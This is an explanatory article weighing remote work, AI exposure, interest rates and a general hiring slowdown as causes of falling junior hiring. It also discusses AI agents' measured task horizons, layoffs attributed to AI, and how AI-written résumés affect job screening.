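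This makes it easy to blame the wrong cause. Financial analysts, for example, can do much of their work at home, and AI can do part of the junior work. If banks hired fewer junior analysts because training them remotely was too much trouble, while builders hired as many young carpenters as before, a researcher who measured only AI exposure would attribute the whole difference to AI. Economists call this omitted-variable bias. Researchers can address it by measuring both remote work and AI exposure and looking at jobs where the two differ. Many lawyers can work from home but have relatively low AI exposure, while receptionists have to be at the front desk even though AI could do a lot of their work. Deming points out that junior hiring fell more in jobs like the lawyer's than in jobs like the receptionist's.

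Lambert and Schindler made this comparison with two datasets covering the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025. The first contains 243 million new hires, which Revelio Labs compiled mainly from LinkedIn profiles. The second contains 407 million online job postings. In all four countries, junior workers' share of new hires fell 8 to 11 percentage points below its 2019 level. Entry-level hires dropped by 14 to 29 percent, depending on the country, while senior hires rose by 5 to 21 percent.

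They then estimated how much further the junior share fell in more exposed occupations after 2022, first considering each cause alone and then both together. The table gives the change in percentage points for each standard deviation of exposure, using two ways of grouping the data:

| | Considered alone | Considered together |
|---|---|---|
| Remote work, by firm and broad occupation | −1.88 | −1.57 |
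| AI, by firm and broad occupation | −1.59 | −0.45 |
| Remote work, by state and detailed occupation | −1.69 | −1.42 |
| AI, by state and detailed occupation | −1.34 | −0.41 |

AI looks almost as harmful as remote work when each is considered alone. When both are considered together, AI's estimated effect shrinks by about 70 percent and often can't be distinguished from zero, while the effect of remote work shrinks by only about 16 percent. The UK was a partial exception, since both effects remained significant in one of the comparisons there.

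A typical job with a lot of remote work, such as financial analyst, is about two standard deviations above one with little, such as construction carpenter. By 2025, about one in 20 new analyst hires had shifted from junior to senior workers, relative to the trend for carpenters. About one in 33 postings had started asking for more than three years of experience.

This gap of four to five points measures only how much further the junior share fell in some occupations than in others. If a weak economy lowered the share in every occupation by the same amount, the estimates would not include that part of the fall. The gap therefore doesn't mean that remote work caused half of the overall fall of 8 to 11 points.

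### Is the comparison fair to both explanations?

Lambert and Schindler measured remote work by what employers actually offered, using the share of job ads in 2021 and 2022 that included remote or hybrid work at least one day a week or so. Their main measure of AI exposure, like the payroll study's, is only a language model's estimate. When researchers use two measures to explain the same outcome, the less accurate one tends to look less important, so AI's estimated effect may have shrunk partly because AI exposure is measured badly.

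Lambert and Schindler tested this by simulating a decline caused entirely by AI and adding random errors to the AI measure. Remote work wrongly appeared to be the cause only when the errors were implausibly large. They also tried other measures of both AI and remote work, and remote work had the larger effect in 22 of 24 comparisons. In the two exceptions, the remote-work measure was also an estimate of what people could do rather than a record of what employers offered. This difference between the measures may therefore matter a little, but it probably doesn't explain the main result.

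An error that is larger at firms where people work from home could matter more than random errors. *Organizational Technology Ladders* (2026) presents evidence that firms with more remote jobs in 2021 and 2022 were more likely to be hiring for generative AI by 2024. Deming suggests this is because remote work moved office routines into shared documents, chat messages and customer service tickets that software can read. If remote firms also use more AI than their occupations would suggest, the remote-work measure will pick up some of AI's effect, which a simulation with random errors can't represent.

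Brynjolfsson and colleagues, whose payroll study produced the much-quoted 16 percent decline, have replied using the same remote-work data. In their sample going back to 2018, adjusting for remote work narrowed the gap between the most and least AI-exposed occupations only from 18 points to 15. When they followed Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could, AI exposure still predicted a fall in young workers' share of new hires.

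It is unclear why the two teams disagree. One team used payroll records from a single company's clients, and the other used online profiles, which people may update late or not at all. They also defined beginners differently. The payroll researchers used age, while Lambert and Schindler used Revelio's classification of each job's seniority, so a 40-year-old who changes careers can count as junior.

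In the payroll study, young people also lost the most ground in occupations where Claude's users tended to hand over whole tasks, a pattern that remote work doesn't obviously explain. But after Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for remote work, interest rates and education together, the gap shrank to eight points and was no longer statistically significant. Education accounts for most of that reduction.

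### Remote work and graduate unemployment

Emanuel and colleagues looked at unemployment instead of hiring. Among college graduates under 29, the unemployment rate rose from an average of 3.1 percent in 2017–19 to 3.7 percent in 2022–25. Among older graduates it fell from 1.9 to 1.8 percent, so the increase was specific to young graduates.

Emanuel and colleagues divided occupations into those that people can do remotely, such as software engineering, and those they can't, such as mechanical engineering. In the remote group, young graduates' unemployment rose by almost one percentage point between 2017–19 and 2022–24, while older workers' unemployment fell slightly. In the non-remote group, young graduates did worse than older ones in 2020 but soon recovered. Since a large share of young graduates work in the remote group, the researchers calculated that remote work could explain 64 percent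 of the increase in young graduates' unemployment.

That is most of the increase, but the increase was small. Sixty-four percent of 0.6 percentage points is about 0.4 points, or four more unemployed people for every 1,000 young graduates in the labor force. This figure is approximate because the 64 percent covers the increase up to 2024, while the 3.7 percent includes 2025.

Both rates are well below the 5.7 percent that reporters quoted for recent graduates in 2026, partly because the age group is wider and includes 28-year-olds, who have had longer to find a job. Also, 3.7 percent is an average over four years, including 2022, when jobs were still plentiful, while 5.7 percent describes a single quarter in a worse market. The New York Fed's usual series, for ages 22 to 27, rose by two percentage points between March 2019 and March 2026. Remote work might explain 64 percent of the increase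 that the class of 2026 had heard about, but Emanuel and colleagues did not estimate that.

Like other studies based on the same household survey, this study has to classify unemployed people by their last job, which misclassifies many graduates looking for their first professional job. Those who have never worked have no previous occupation to be classified by.

Emanuel and colleagues also compared occupations with the same AI exposure and found that the differences between younger and older workers remained. They concluded that remote work accounts for most of the increase, but wrote that AI could play a larger part in the future. Their calculation stops in 2024, so it provides little information about the tools employers were using in 2026. Only weaker evidence exists for that year, such as the link with remote work that Fairlie and Wu found in the summer data.

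### Did the decline begin before ChatGPT?

Deming doubts that AI is to blame, mainly because junior hiring began falling too early. He told Gaines that "it looks like the decline in junior hiring actually started" about six months before ChatGPT came out. By his reading of Lambert and Schindler's data, the junior share of new hires was already about five percentage points below its 2019 level when ChatGPT was released. Even in early 2024, only 5.4 percent of US firms had adopted AI.

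In *Mistaking a Hiring Freeze for a Robot* (2026), Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, makes a similar argument about unemployment. He points out that recent graduates' unemployment rate diverged from other workers' in early 2022, when companies had barely begun to use AI.

*AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026) makes the most thorough case that the decline began before ChatGPT. It uses unemployment insurance records to show that the risk of unemployment in AI-exposed occupations started to rise in early 2022 and leveled off after ChatGPT's release. If AI was the cause, the risk should have risen faster after the release. Those records miss graduates who have never had a job, so the paper also examines more than 10 million LinkedIn profiles. Before ChatGPT's release, the classes of 2021 and 2022 were already getting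 a smaller share of the most exposed jobs than earlier classes had at the same stage. They were also getting fewer of the better-paid jobs, whether or not AI could do them, which suggests that the trouble extended beyond AI-exposed work.

This is strong evidence that something other than ChatGPT started the decline, but it doesn't show that the same thing kept it going. ChatGPT could still have made the decline worse after its release.

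Figures from Employ America, which argues against blaming AI, show that recent graduates lost ground faster after ChatGPT's release than before it. The gap between their employment rate and that of all workers peaked at 12.1 points in the summer of 2021. It had shrunk by 0.6 points when ChatGPT came out more than a year later, and it shrank by another full point in the year after that. Few companies had put AI to much use by 2023, though, so the faster decline is not good evidence that AI was to blame.

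The payroll data allow a better test because they go back to 2018. During the pandemic, young people in the most AI-exposed occupations did unusually well because many could work from home. Their employment rose about 13 points relative to the least exposed occupations by mid-2020 and has since fallen about 30 points. The first 13 points of that fall undid the pandemic gain, and by November 2022 their relative employment was roughly back to its 2018 and 2019 level. It has since fallen about 17 points further. A return to normal would explain the decline until late 2022, which Deming and Slok emphasize, but not the decline since then.

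Some of the payroll evidence also points to a later start for any effect of AI. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (February 2026) that once they adjusted for the troubles of individual firms, the decline became significant only in 2024. They accepted that other factors had probably caused at least part of the earlier fall. A start in 2024 would fit the spread of AI through workplaces much better than one in 2022, although the estimates with this adjustment have since weakened.

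The timing is also a problem for the remote work explanation. Remote work peaked in 2020 and 2021, when the junior share of new hires dipped, but Lambert and Schindler place the main break in late 2022, after many people had returned to the office. They suggest that companies adjusted their hiring only once emergency arrangements had become permanent. That is plausible, and the hiring boom of 2021 and 2022 may also have hidden the damage for a while. But if remote work could take two years to affect hiring, the start dates of remote work and ChatGPT are weak evidence about whether either caused the break.

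### Fewer hires in most industries

The Economic Policy Institute thinks the main cause is that employers are hiring fewer people of all kinds. It uses the *hires rate*, the number of people hired in a month as a share of total employment. For every 1,000 jobs, employers made about 41 hires a month in the year to March 2023 and about 33 in the year to March 2026. The rate was last that low in 2013 and 2014, when the country was still recovering from the Great Recession.

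The monthly rate of quits, layoffs and other departures also fell over the same period, from about 39 per 1,000 jobs to 33. Economists call this a "low-hire, low-fire" market. It can be comfortable for people who already have jobs, and the national unemployment rate stays low because few of them lose those jobs, but it doesn't protect new graduates, who still have to find one. The St. Louis Fed's *It's (Still) the Business Cycle* (2026) reports that the share of newly graduated entrants with a job fell by 3.2 percentage points after April 2023, while the share among people aged 25 to 64 barely changed.

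The institute argues against AI as the cause because the slowdown affected most industries and hiring fell less in those where young graduates tend to work. The information sector, which includes software and media companies, lost 8.5 percent of its jobs between 2023 and 2026 but employs only 2.3 percent of young graduates. A broader definition of high tech covers about one young graduate in ten, and employment there fell by only 0.7 percent.

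But growth was very uneven across the industries that matter most to graduates. Private education and health services, which employ 22 percent of graduates, grew by 11 percent in those three years. Professional and business services, which employ 19 percent, shrank by 1.8 percent, and finance shrank slightly, so a nursing graduate and a marketing graduate would have found very different job markets. Industry totals also can't show whether a bank replaced beginners with experienced workers, since its total employment would stay the same.

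The Economic Policy Institute's other argument is that unemployment rose by similar amounts among young people with and without degrees. This argument relies on a large difference in AI exposure between the two groups. On a scale where the average occupation scores zero, young graduates' jobs average 1.00 and the jobs of young people without degrees average −0.61.

But unemployment could have risen for different reasons in the two groups. The institute's own figures show that hiring fell most in leisure and hospitality, where young people without degrees are more than twice as likely to work as young graduates. Hiring slowed less in the industries where graduates work, yet graduates' unemployment rose about as much. An additional cause, such as AI or remote work, could have affected graduates in particular.

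A general hiring slowdown, instead of AI, might also explain the payroll study's results. Jobs exposed to AI often require a degree, so more of the people in them start work at 22 or later, and a hiring freeze would block their entry at the age the study examines. Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked this by looking at people aged 18 to 21 and at occupations that don't require a degree. They found a similar gap between more and less exposed jobs in both. The slowdown therefore probably made things worse for everyone starting out, but it probably wasn't why beginners in more exposed jobs did so much worse than others.

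Saying that graduates can't find jobs because employers aren't hiring mostly restates the problem, since the low hiring also needs an explanation. Employers were still cautious in the spring of 2026. The monthly hires rate fell from 3.5 percent in March to 3.2 percent in April amid uncertainty about the war with Iran, according to The Daily Upside.

### Interest rates, tariffs, taxes and more graduates

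Interest rates are the most popular explanation for the slowdown. The Federal Reserve began raising them in March 2022, which made borrowing more expensive and expansion less attractive, and Frank and colleagues found that how AI-exposed occupations fared closely tracked the Fed's rate. ChatGPT's release seemed to have a large effect on unemployment in those occupations when their model left out interest rates, but the effect almost disappeared when the model allowed higher rates to hurt exposed occupations more. Economists at Google also blamed interest rates for the payroll results, according to Fortune (2026), though Google sells AI and has a stake in the answer.

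Brynjolfsson and colleagues got the opposite result. Adjusting for how sensitive each occupation is to interest rates left their 18-point gap unchanged. The most sensitive occupations, such as those in construction, tend to have little exposure to AI. But their measure of sensitivity comes from rate changes before 2020, which mainly affected industries that make goods, so it may not capture what happened to software companies in 2022. A better argument for their view is that the gap kept widening while interest rates stopped rising and then fell. Rates could still be responsible if employers respond very slowly, but that becomes less likely each year.

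Slok adds trade disputes and slower immigration to the list. Rogelberg (2026), in *Gen Z graduates are blaming AI for their unemployment woes*, reports that Slok found industries such as warehousing and payroll services exposed to these pressures as well as to AI. Uncertainty about tariffs can make companies postpone hiring, but the big tariff increases came in 2025, three years after graduates began to fall behind by Slok's dating. If ChatGPT came too late to start the decline, the tariff increases did too, though both could have made it worse.

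A change in tax law fits the early timing better. From 2022, companies had to spread the deduction for research costs, including software developers' salaries, over five years. A startup that took in $1 million and spent all of it on developers could deduct at most $200,000 in the first year, so it would owe tax on at least $800,000 despite making no profit. Frank and colleagues consider this a possible cause but know of no peer-reviewed estimate of its effect on jobs. The tax change can't explain much of the payroll result, which hardly changes when the researchers leave out computer occupations and shrinks only a little when they leave out technology firms.

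Graduates may also be facing more competition from one another. The Economic Policy Institute found that a growing share of young graduates were looking for work and that employment had not kept up. The St. Louis Fed, however, found that slightly fewer new graduates were working or looking for work than in April 2023. Both findings could be right, because the institute studied everyone aged 22 to 27 with only a four-year degree, most of whom had graduated some time before. An oversupply of graduates overall is possible but not established. The evidence is clearer for particular subjects, above all computer science.

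### What data would separate the causes?

Cappelli is sympathetic to the idea that remote work hurts beginners, but Lambert and Schindler's paper did not convince him. He told Lichtenberg that it had "only very indirect measures of remote work and even less measures of AI use." He thought it showed that the people who work remotely are also the people who use AI, but not that remote work or AI use reduced hiring.

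The first half of Cappelli's criticism is a little harsh. Besides rating occupations, Lambert and Schindler checked which firms had advertised remote or hybrid jobs in 2021 and 2022. The junior share of hiring later fell by 0.7 to 1.2 percentage points more at those firms than at similar firms that hadn't advertised such jobs. Lambert and Schindler still couldn't tell from an ad how often people came to the office, or whether a new hire's boss was there on the same days. Cappelli is right about AI, and Lambert and Schindler acknowledge that they had no comparable record of which firms used it. The same applies to the New York Fed study, which also rated occupations by what people could do remotely and by what AI could do.

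Cappelli also thinks some companies paused entry-level hiring in 2022 and 2023 to see what AI would be able to do. Those companies would have cut hiring because of AI while using little or none of it, which would be hard to detect even with good records. Frank and colleagues cite an experiment that counts against this idea. Employers who saw evidence of AI's abilities raised their estimates of how much work it could automate but did not change their hiring plans.

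To separate the causes, researchers would need to track whom each team at the same companies hired over several years, how many days its members worked together in person, and which AI tools they used. They could compare teams that differ in only one of these respects. If AI is the main cause, companies should hire fewer beginners after adopting it, even on teams that come in five days a week. If remote work is the main cause, scattered teams should hire fewer beginners even if they hardly use AI. A general slowdown should affect both kinds of team about equally.

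Parts of such a data set already exist. Ramp records what firms spend on AI but not where their employees work, and ADP records whom firms hire but not which firms use AI. Combining such sources wouldn't solve the problem that companies choose their own policies. A company that is doing badly, for example, might cut junior hiring and office space at the same time. Return-to-office orders could help with part of this problem, because some companies have brought staff back while their use of AI was still growing. If those companies start hiring beginners again, as the one in the New York Fed study did, remote work was probably why they had cut back. If they don't, AI becomes a more likely cause.

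## Why do new AI agents worry job seekers?

Vaishali Hireraddi, the business analytics student who had applied for 500 jobs, told Semafor that "every other day, a new AI agent is being released in the market," and asked, "What am I doing with my life?" She was not one of the graduates who booed, and she gave the interview before Schmidt's speech. Schmidt later offered Arizona's graduates teams of agents as helpers, but someone whose only two job offers were unpaid could easily see the same agents as competitors.

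"Every other day" overstates how often companies release the AI models that agents run on. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI, logs its measurements by date in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. In 2026 it added OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on February 4, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex on February 20, GPT-5.4 on April 10, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on April 15, and an early measurement of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on May 8, the day of the Central Florida ceremony. It also listed three recent models it had not measured: Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5. That makes nine models in about three months, or roughly one every ten days, though the dates are for METR's measurements and some of the models had come out earlier.

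A model is only one part of an agent, though. To build an agent, a developer connects a model to tools, such as a web browser or a spreadsheet program, and adds software that feeds each result back to the model so it can choose the next step. Many companies can build agents on the same model, so if Hireraddi meant agents of every kind, her estimate may even have been too low.

### One assignment for a junior analyst

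Suppose a bank asks a junior analyst for a memo on why more customers are falling behind on their credit card payments. The analyst has to gather the data, clean it, chart it and draft the memo. A chatbot can help at every stage, but the analyst has to do the steps in between, such as copying the chatbot's code, running it and pasting back the error message. An agent with access to the bank's files can attempt all four stages from a single instruction.

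The agent gathers the data by searching the bank's database and downloading competitors' public reports. Someone still has to check that the figures are comparable. If one bank counts a payment as late after 30 days and another after 90, the comparison is misleading even if the agent copied every number correctly.

Cleaning the data means removing duplicates, fixing dates and finding gaps. Agents are good at this because it is mostly programming, and they can run the program to see whether it works. But some odd numbers are correct. For example, if two branches merged in April, the surviving branch will show a sudden jump in late payments. An agent with no record of the merger might report trouble at that branch or delete the jump as an error, while a colleague who remembers the merger would quickly recognize the cause.

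The agent can then make the charts almost immediately, and a person mainly needs to check that the scale doesn't exaggerate a small change. The memo needs more attention, because although an agent can write a fluent explanation of why customers are paying late, someone at the bank has to decide whether it is true, what to do about it, and who is responsible if the decision goes wrong.

Small error rates add up over an assignment like this. If the agent gets each of the four stages right 90 percent of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it gets all four right only about 66 percent of the time. So the bank can't forward the memo to the head of lending without checking it first.

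Suppose a beginner would need 12 hours for the whole assignment, while instructing the agent and checking its work takes two. The bank could give those two hours of work to a senior analyst, who knows about the merger, and do without the beginner. Or it could give them to the beginner, who could then produce six memos in the time one used to take, if there is demand for that many. For a graduate looking for work, the bank's choice matters at least as much as the quality of the agent.

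According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*, the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan expects supervision and verification to take up more of a job as its core tasks shrink. He compares this to a sandwich whose bun grows as the meat shrinks. The change would keep people employed, but it would favor those who can already recognize mistakes.

Some employers are trying to train beginners for this kind of work. Semafor reported that Citadel Securities is changing its first-year analyst program to put more weight on critical thinking, and that the accounting firm KPMG is testing a program for 1,000 audit interns that focuses on problem solving and communication. IBM said it was tripling its entry-level hiring in 2026, partly to have mid-career staff in five years.

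### How long a task can agents finish?

METR measures agents by the length of the tasks they can complete. To determine a task's length, it pays experts in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the task and records how long they take. It then has an agent try tasks of different lengths and fits a curve showing how the agent's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The length at which the chance is 50 percent is the agent's *time horizon*. The horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long the agent works, and agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

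| Model | When METR reported it | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | About 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | About a work week |

The figures for the two Claude models come from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, guessed in January that the record would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. The estimate for Opus 4.6 is very uncertain, ranging from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to test it properly.

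METR's newest tests, described in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), address part of this problem by adding much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. The last row of the table is therefore not strictly comparable with the others. The length of the tasks agents can handle is now doubling about every 3.6 months, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). At that rate it grows about tenfold in a year, so if agents could handle a four-hour task when a student started a one-year master's program, they could handle a 40-hour one by the time the student finished.

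These results are especially relevant to beginners. METR compares its tasks to the work of a new hire or freelancer because the people it tests know nothing about the project beforehand. An employee who already knows the company's systems would often be faster. But the people METR tests have about five years of professional experience on average, so a new graduate might need considerably longer than they do.

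The horizon is also easy to misread as a measure of general reliability. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A manager who doesn't know in advance which tasks it will fail has to check all of its work.

Agents do much worse when no program can mark the answer right or wrong. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in the November tests, METR asked models to design new tests for AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI gave six leading models tasks from its own employees' work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee.

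Data from inside AI companies suggest an even larger gap between tests and real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimated that by September the best models should have been able to complete 27-hour test tasks with 80 percent reliability. By Naam's comparison, the equivalent figures for real work were only about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Naam extrapolated the 27-hour figure from other test scores, and METR did not measure it, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Research at an AI company is also probably harder than most junior office work. But like that research, the analyst's memo reaches a conclusion that nobody can check automatically.

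METR's results are therefore a good reason to expect agents to take over a growing share of well-defined computer work, but they don't show how many jobs will disappear. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) makes the same point about METR's chart and adds that chief executives have changed their companies' strategies because AI might eventually replace whole departments.

### The layoffs in the news

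Graduates were also reading about companies that said AI had already let them cut staff. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, was the closest case to what Hireraddi feared. Semafor reported that it cut a fifth of its employees after concluding that thousands of AI agents could do their work. Axios reported that Meta, Pinterest and Block had recently cited automating some tasks when they announced layoffs.

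Other announcements affected the kinds of office jobs that graduates often start in. Around the time of the ceremonies, the bank Standard Chartered said it would cut more than 15 percent of its back-office roles by 2030, in areas such as human resources, risk and compliance. Its chief executive, Bill Winters, spoke of replacing "lower-value human capital." The Next Web's *Gen Z is not booing AI* (2026) connects the boos to these cuts and to 8,000 job cuts at Meta. The article quotes no graduate who had either announcement in mind, but Winters's remark is unlikely to have reassured graduates hoping to work in areas like bank compliance.

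Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* that Goldman Sachs economists Sarah Dong and Joseph Briggs counted 208,000 announced layoffs that companies attributed to AI from May 2023 through October 2026, an average of about 5,000 a month. The count leaves out hiring freezes and positions that companies don't refill when someone quits.

Goldman has separately estimated the net number of jobs lost to AI, regardless of what companies say. Its estimate was about 16,000 a month in April and 11,000 by June. These figures come from a statistical model, so they are less certain than a count, but they are more relevant to job seekers.

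The most frequently updated count comes from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs. Employers attributed a record 38,579 announced cuts to AI in May, about 40 percent of that month's total. The number had fallen to 1,265 by October. It then jumped to 20,992 in November, according to CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), an article from a Chinese financial news site. That brought the AI-attributed total for the first 11 months of 2026 to 142,393, or 21 percent of all announced cuts.

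The announced job cuts attributed to AI are small compared with ordinary turnover. US employers laid off 1.6 million people in September, about 1 percent of their workers, and hired 5.4 million, Lichtenberg writes. The cuts attributed to AI averaged about 12,900 a month in 2026, less than one for every 100 layoffs. Even May's record equaled only about 2.4 percent of September's layoffs. The comparison is rough because announced cuts can take years to happen, and some never do.

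Layoffs of all kinds were unusually rare in 2026. In November, the four-week average of new unemployment claims was the lowest on record. Employers had announced 692,510 job cuts by the end of that month, 41 percent fewer than in the same period of 2025 (Blumenfeld, 2026, *Challenger Report*). A graduate who judged the economy by headlines about AI layoffs would have thought total layoffs were rising when they were falling.

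### A reason for layoffs, or an excuse?

Peter Cappelli, the Wharton professor who doubted the remote work study, also doubts what companies say about AI. He hears from employers that AI is "mainly an excuse for layoffs and not hiring," he told Lichtenberg (2026) in *What if remote work—or the millennial boss*. He thinks they want to cut staff anyway to get more work out of the people who remain.

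The monthly numbers partly support Cappelli. The count of job cuts attributed to AI fell 30-fold between May and October, then rose 16-fold in November, far more than AI's abilities could have changed. The count follows the timing of a few large corporate announcements, so it is a poor measure of what AI can do. Companies also have an incentive to mention AI, since investors may prefer a story about new technology to one about weak sales. Market and economic conditions were the top reason companies gave for November's cuts, at about a third, ahead of AI at 28 percent, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026).

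But a company that exaggerates AI's role may still be using it to replace some workers. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) suggests checking whether the company's plan names the work that AI will change. Procter & Gamble plans to use automation to cut its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 percent by 2030. By that test, its announcement is more credible than most because it names a department, a method and a date. Andy Challenger, an executive at the firm that counts the job cuts, said consumer goods makers and insurers were now tying AI to long-term plans of this kind, whereas technology companies had made most of the earlier announcements.

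Companies can also cut jobs because of AI without using AI to do the work. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, presented its cuts as a way to move money from payroll to AI investment, according to The Next Web. Challenger said in April that whether or not AI was replacing the jobs, the money for them was going to AI. The reason for the cuts matters to a graduate choosing a career. If Meta is cutting staff to pay for data centers, the jobs it cuts may not be the ones AI does best, so learning which tasks AI can do wouldn't help a graduate much in avoiding those jobs.

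Goldman's economists found weaker job growth and higher unemployment in the parts of the economy that use AI more, and they see losses mainly in marketing, graphic design, customer service and some technology jobs. In August they described the effects on hiring as "limited to a narrow set of industries and workers" (quoted in Wilkins, 2026, *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*). By late October, Goldman said in a memo that the impact had spread to finance, telecommunications and administrative services. The link between AI use and weaker employment doesn't prove that AI caused the losses, since an industry might use more AI because it is under pressure to cut costs. Axios cites research in which the consulting firm EY-Parthenon concluded that AI was creating more jobs than it eliminated.

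Cappelli is probably right about many individual announcements, but the low number of layoffs in 2026 doesn't rule out more later. Goldman expects layoffs to stay low for about another year and AI to displace more workers after that, particularly in a recession. Briggs estimated in October that up to 9 percent of workers could lose their jobs during the transition. He noted that since the 1980s, routine jobs such as clerical work have disappeared mostly during recessions and haven't returned. The argument is reasonable but hard to disprove, because people can always attribute the lack of losses so far to a healthy economy.

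### From release to everyday use

A new agent can't take over work at a company that doesn't use it. The Census Bureau's regular survey of businesses found that 25.0 percent of US establishments were using AI, according to figures Goldman published in December. The share was above 60 percent among computing and publishing firms. Growth in AI use had slowed among businesses with fewer than ten employees.

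Businesses almost certainly expect the share of establishments using AI to rise by about three percentage points within six months, from 25.0 percent to 28.2 percent. Lichtenberg writes that the 28.2 percent is in addition to current users, which would more than double the total. But Goldman compares the current 25.0 percent with a forecast of 22.7 percent that businesses made six months earlier, which makes sense only if the forecast includes existing users.

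The share of establishments that use AI is also a poor guide to the share of jobs in those establishments. Suppose a town has nine shops with five employees each and one insurance office with 500, and only the office uses AI. Then 10 percent of the town's workplaces use AI, but that office employs 92 percent of the workers. Nationally, more than half of establishments with over 250 employees expect to be using AI within six months. A graduate who wants to work for a large company is therefore much more likely to encounter AI than one would expect from the 25 percent figure.

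However, the survey counts any use of AI in any part of the business. A bakery that asks a chatbot to write an advertisement counts the same as a company that runs thousands of agents, so the share using agents to do whole assignments must be lower than 25 percent. Hireraddi could see new agents appear every few days, but most employers were adopting the technology much more slowly.

### Applying for jobs when everyone has AI

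AI can make it harder to find a job even if it never replaces workers. Employers often use software to search résumés for particular skills, or to rank them, before a recruiter reads any. Hireraddi had Claude tailor her résumés. She also paid $100 a month for it to build projects that looked just good enough to show recruiters. One of them, which she posted on LinkedIn, is a program that predicts whether an online shopper intends to buy something.

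This is reasonable for each applicant, but it makes keywords and projects weaker evidence of skill. Suppose 100 people apply for a job and 20 of them are well qualified. Software screens the résumés, and the recruiter has time to read 20 of those that pass, picked at random. In the first column below, applicants write their own résumés, and the software passes 80 percent of the qualified applicants and 20 percent of the rest. In the other two columns, everyone uses AI to add the right keywords, and 95 percent of both groups pass.

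| | Nobody uses AI | Everyone uses AI | Everyone uses AI, and twice as many apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Well-qualified applicants | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Résumés the software lets through | 32 | 95 | 190 |
| Well-qualified people among them | 16 | 19 | 38 |
| Résumés the recruiter reads | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Chance that a well-qualified applicant's résumé is read | 50% | 20% | 10% |

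The last column reflects the doubling of applications per LinkedIn posting since 2022. A well-qualified applicant's chance of reaching a human reader falls from one in two to one in ten, even though the employer is filling the same job. The employer also does worse, because on average well-qualified people wrote ten of the 20 résumés the recruiter reads in the first case, but only four in the other two.

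An applicant acting alone cannot escape this by refusing to use AI. In the last case, a well-qualified person who wrote a résumé without AI would have about an 8 percent chance of reaching the recruiter, compared with 10 percent for one who used it.

Real screening is less random than this, and good software might use more than keywords to recognize a qualified applicant. Employers can also respond by giving tests, interviewing more people in person, or relying on staff recommendations. Tests and interviews would help graduates whose skills don't show up in a résumé, while recommendations would mostly help those who already know someone at the company.

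## Will the gains from AI go to only a few people?

In 2026, American workers received the smallest share of the country's income on record, while corporate profits reached record highs. Most of the fall in workers' share came before companies used AI much, so AI can't be the main cause. AI has had a clearer effect on stock prices, and higher stock prices mostly benefit the wealthy.

### Who raised the fear

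Few of the graduates whom reporters interviewed in May talked about who would profit from AI. Kareen Gill, whose objections included billionaires getting richer, came closest in the NPR story that Michigan Public carried. Commentators went further. One wrote in Retail Banker International that many graduates see AI as part of a familiar system in which large technology companies and their investors keep the gains, while everyone else bears the risks through layoffs, hiring freezes and student debt. The writer added that a graduate lucky enough to find a job may have to do several people's work. The article quotes no graduates, so it is one observer's interpretation of the boos.

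Most of the poll questions reporters quoted that spring were about jobs. The Axios Harris question, about harm to "people like you," came closest to asking who gains. But people can expect AI to harm them without thinking its gains will go to only a few.

In a Federal Reserve survey of households, workers who used AI were more likely to say it would improve their careers than that it would replace their jobs, Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr said in a July speech. People who expect to benefit from AI are probably quicker to try it, though, so this doesn't show that using it helps. Barr (2026) also reported in *Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards* that 43 percent of workers with a graduate degree had used AI in the previous month, compared with 10 percent of those with a high school education or less. If the gains go to people who use AI, college graduates are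 better placed than most.

### Where a company's savings can go

Suppose a marketing agency takes in $10 million a year. It pays its staff $6 million and spends $3 million on rent and other costs, which leaves a profit of $1 million. When 15 beginners leave, the agency doesn't replace them. It saves $1 million in pay and benefits and spends $200,000 on AI subscriptions that do their work. The remaining $800,000 could end up in any of four places (amounts are in millions of dollars):

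| Who gets the $800,000 | Staff pay | Agency's profit | Paid to the AI company | Paid by customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 6.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 10.0 |
| The agency's owners | 5.0 | 1.8 | 0.2 | 10.0 |
| The remaining staff | 5.8 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 10.0 |
| Customers, through lower prices | 5.0 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 9.2 |
| The AI company, through higher fees | 5.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 10.0 |

Which of these happens depends largely on competition. If rival agencies buy the same software, they will probably cut their prices to win business, and customers will get most of the money. If only one AI company sells software that is good enough, it can raise its fees until the agency is barely better off than before. The remaining staff will get a large share only if the agency would struggle to replace them. Several of these groups would probably get something.

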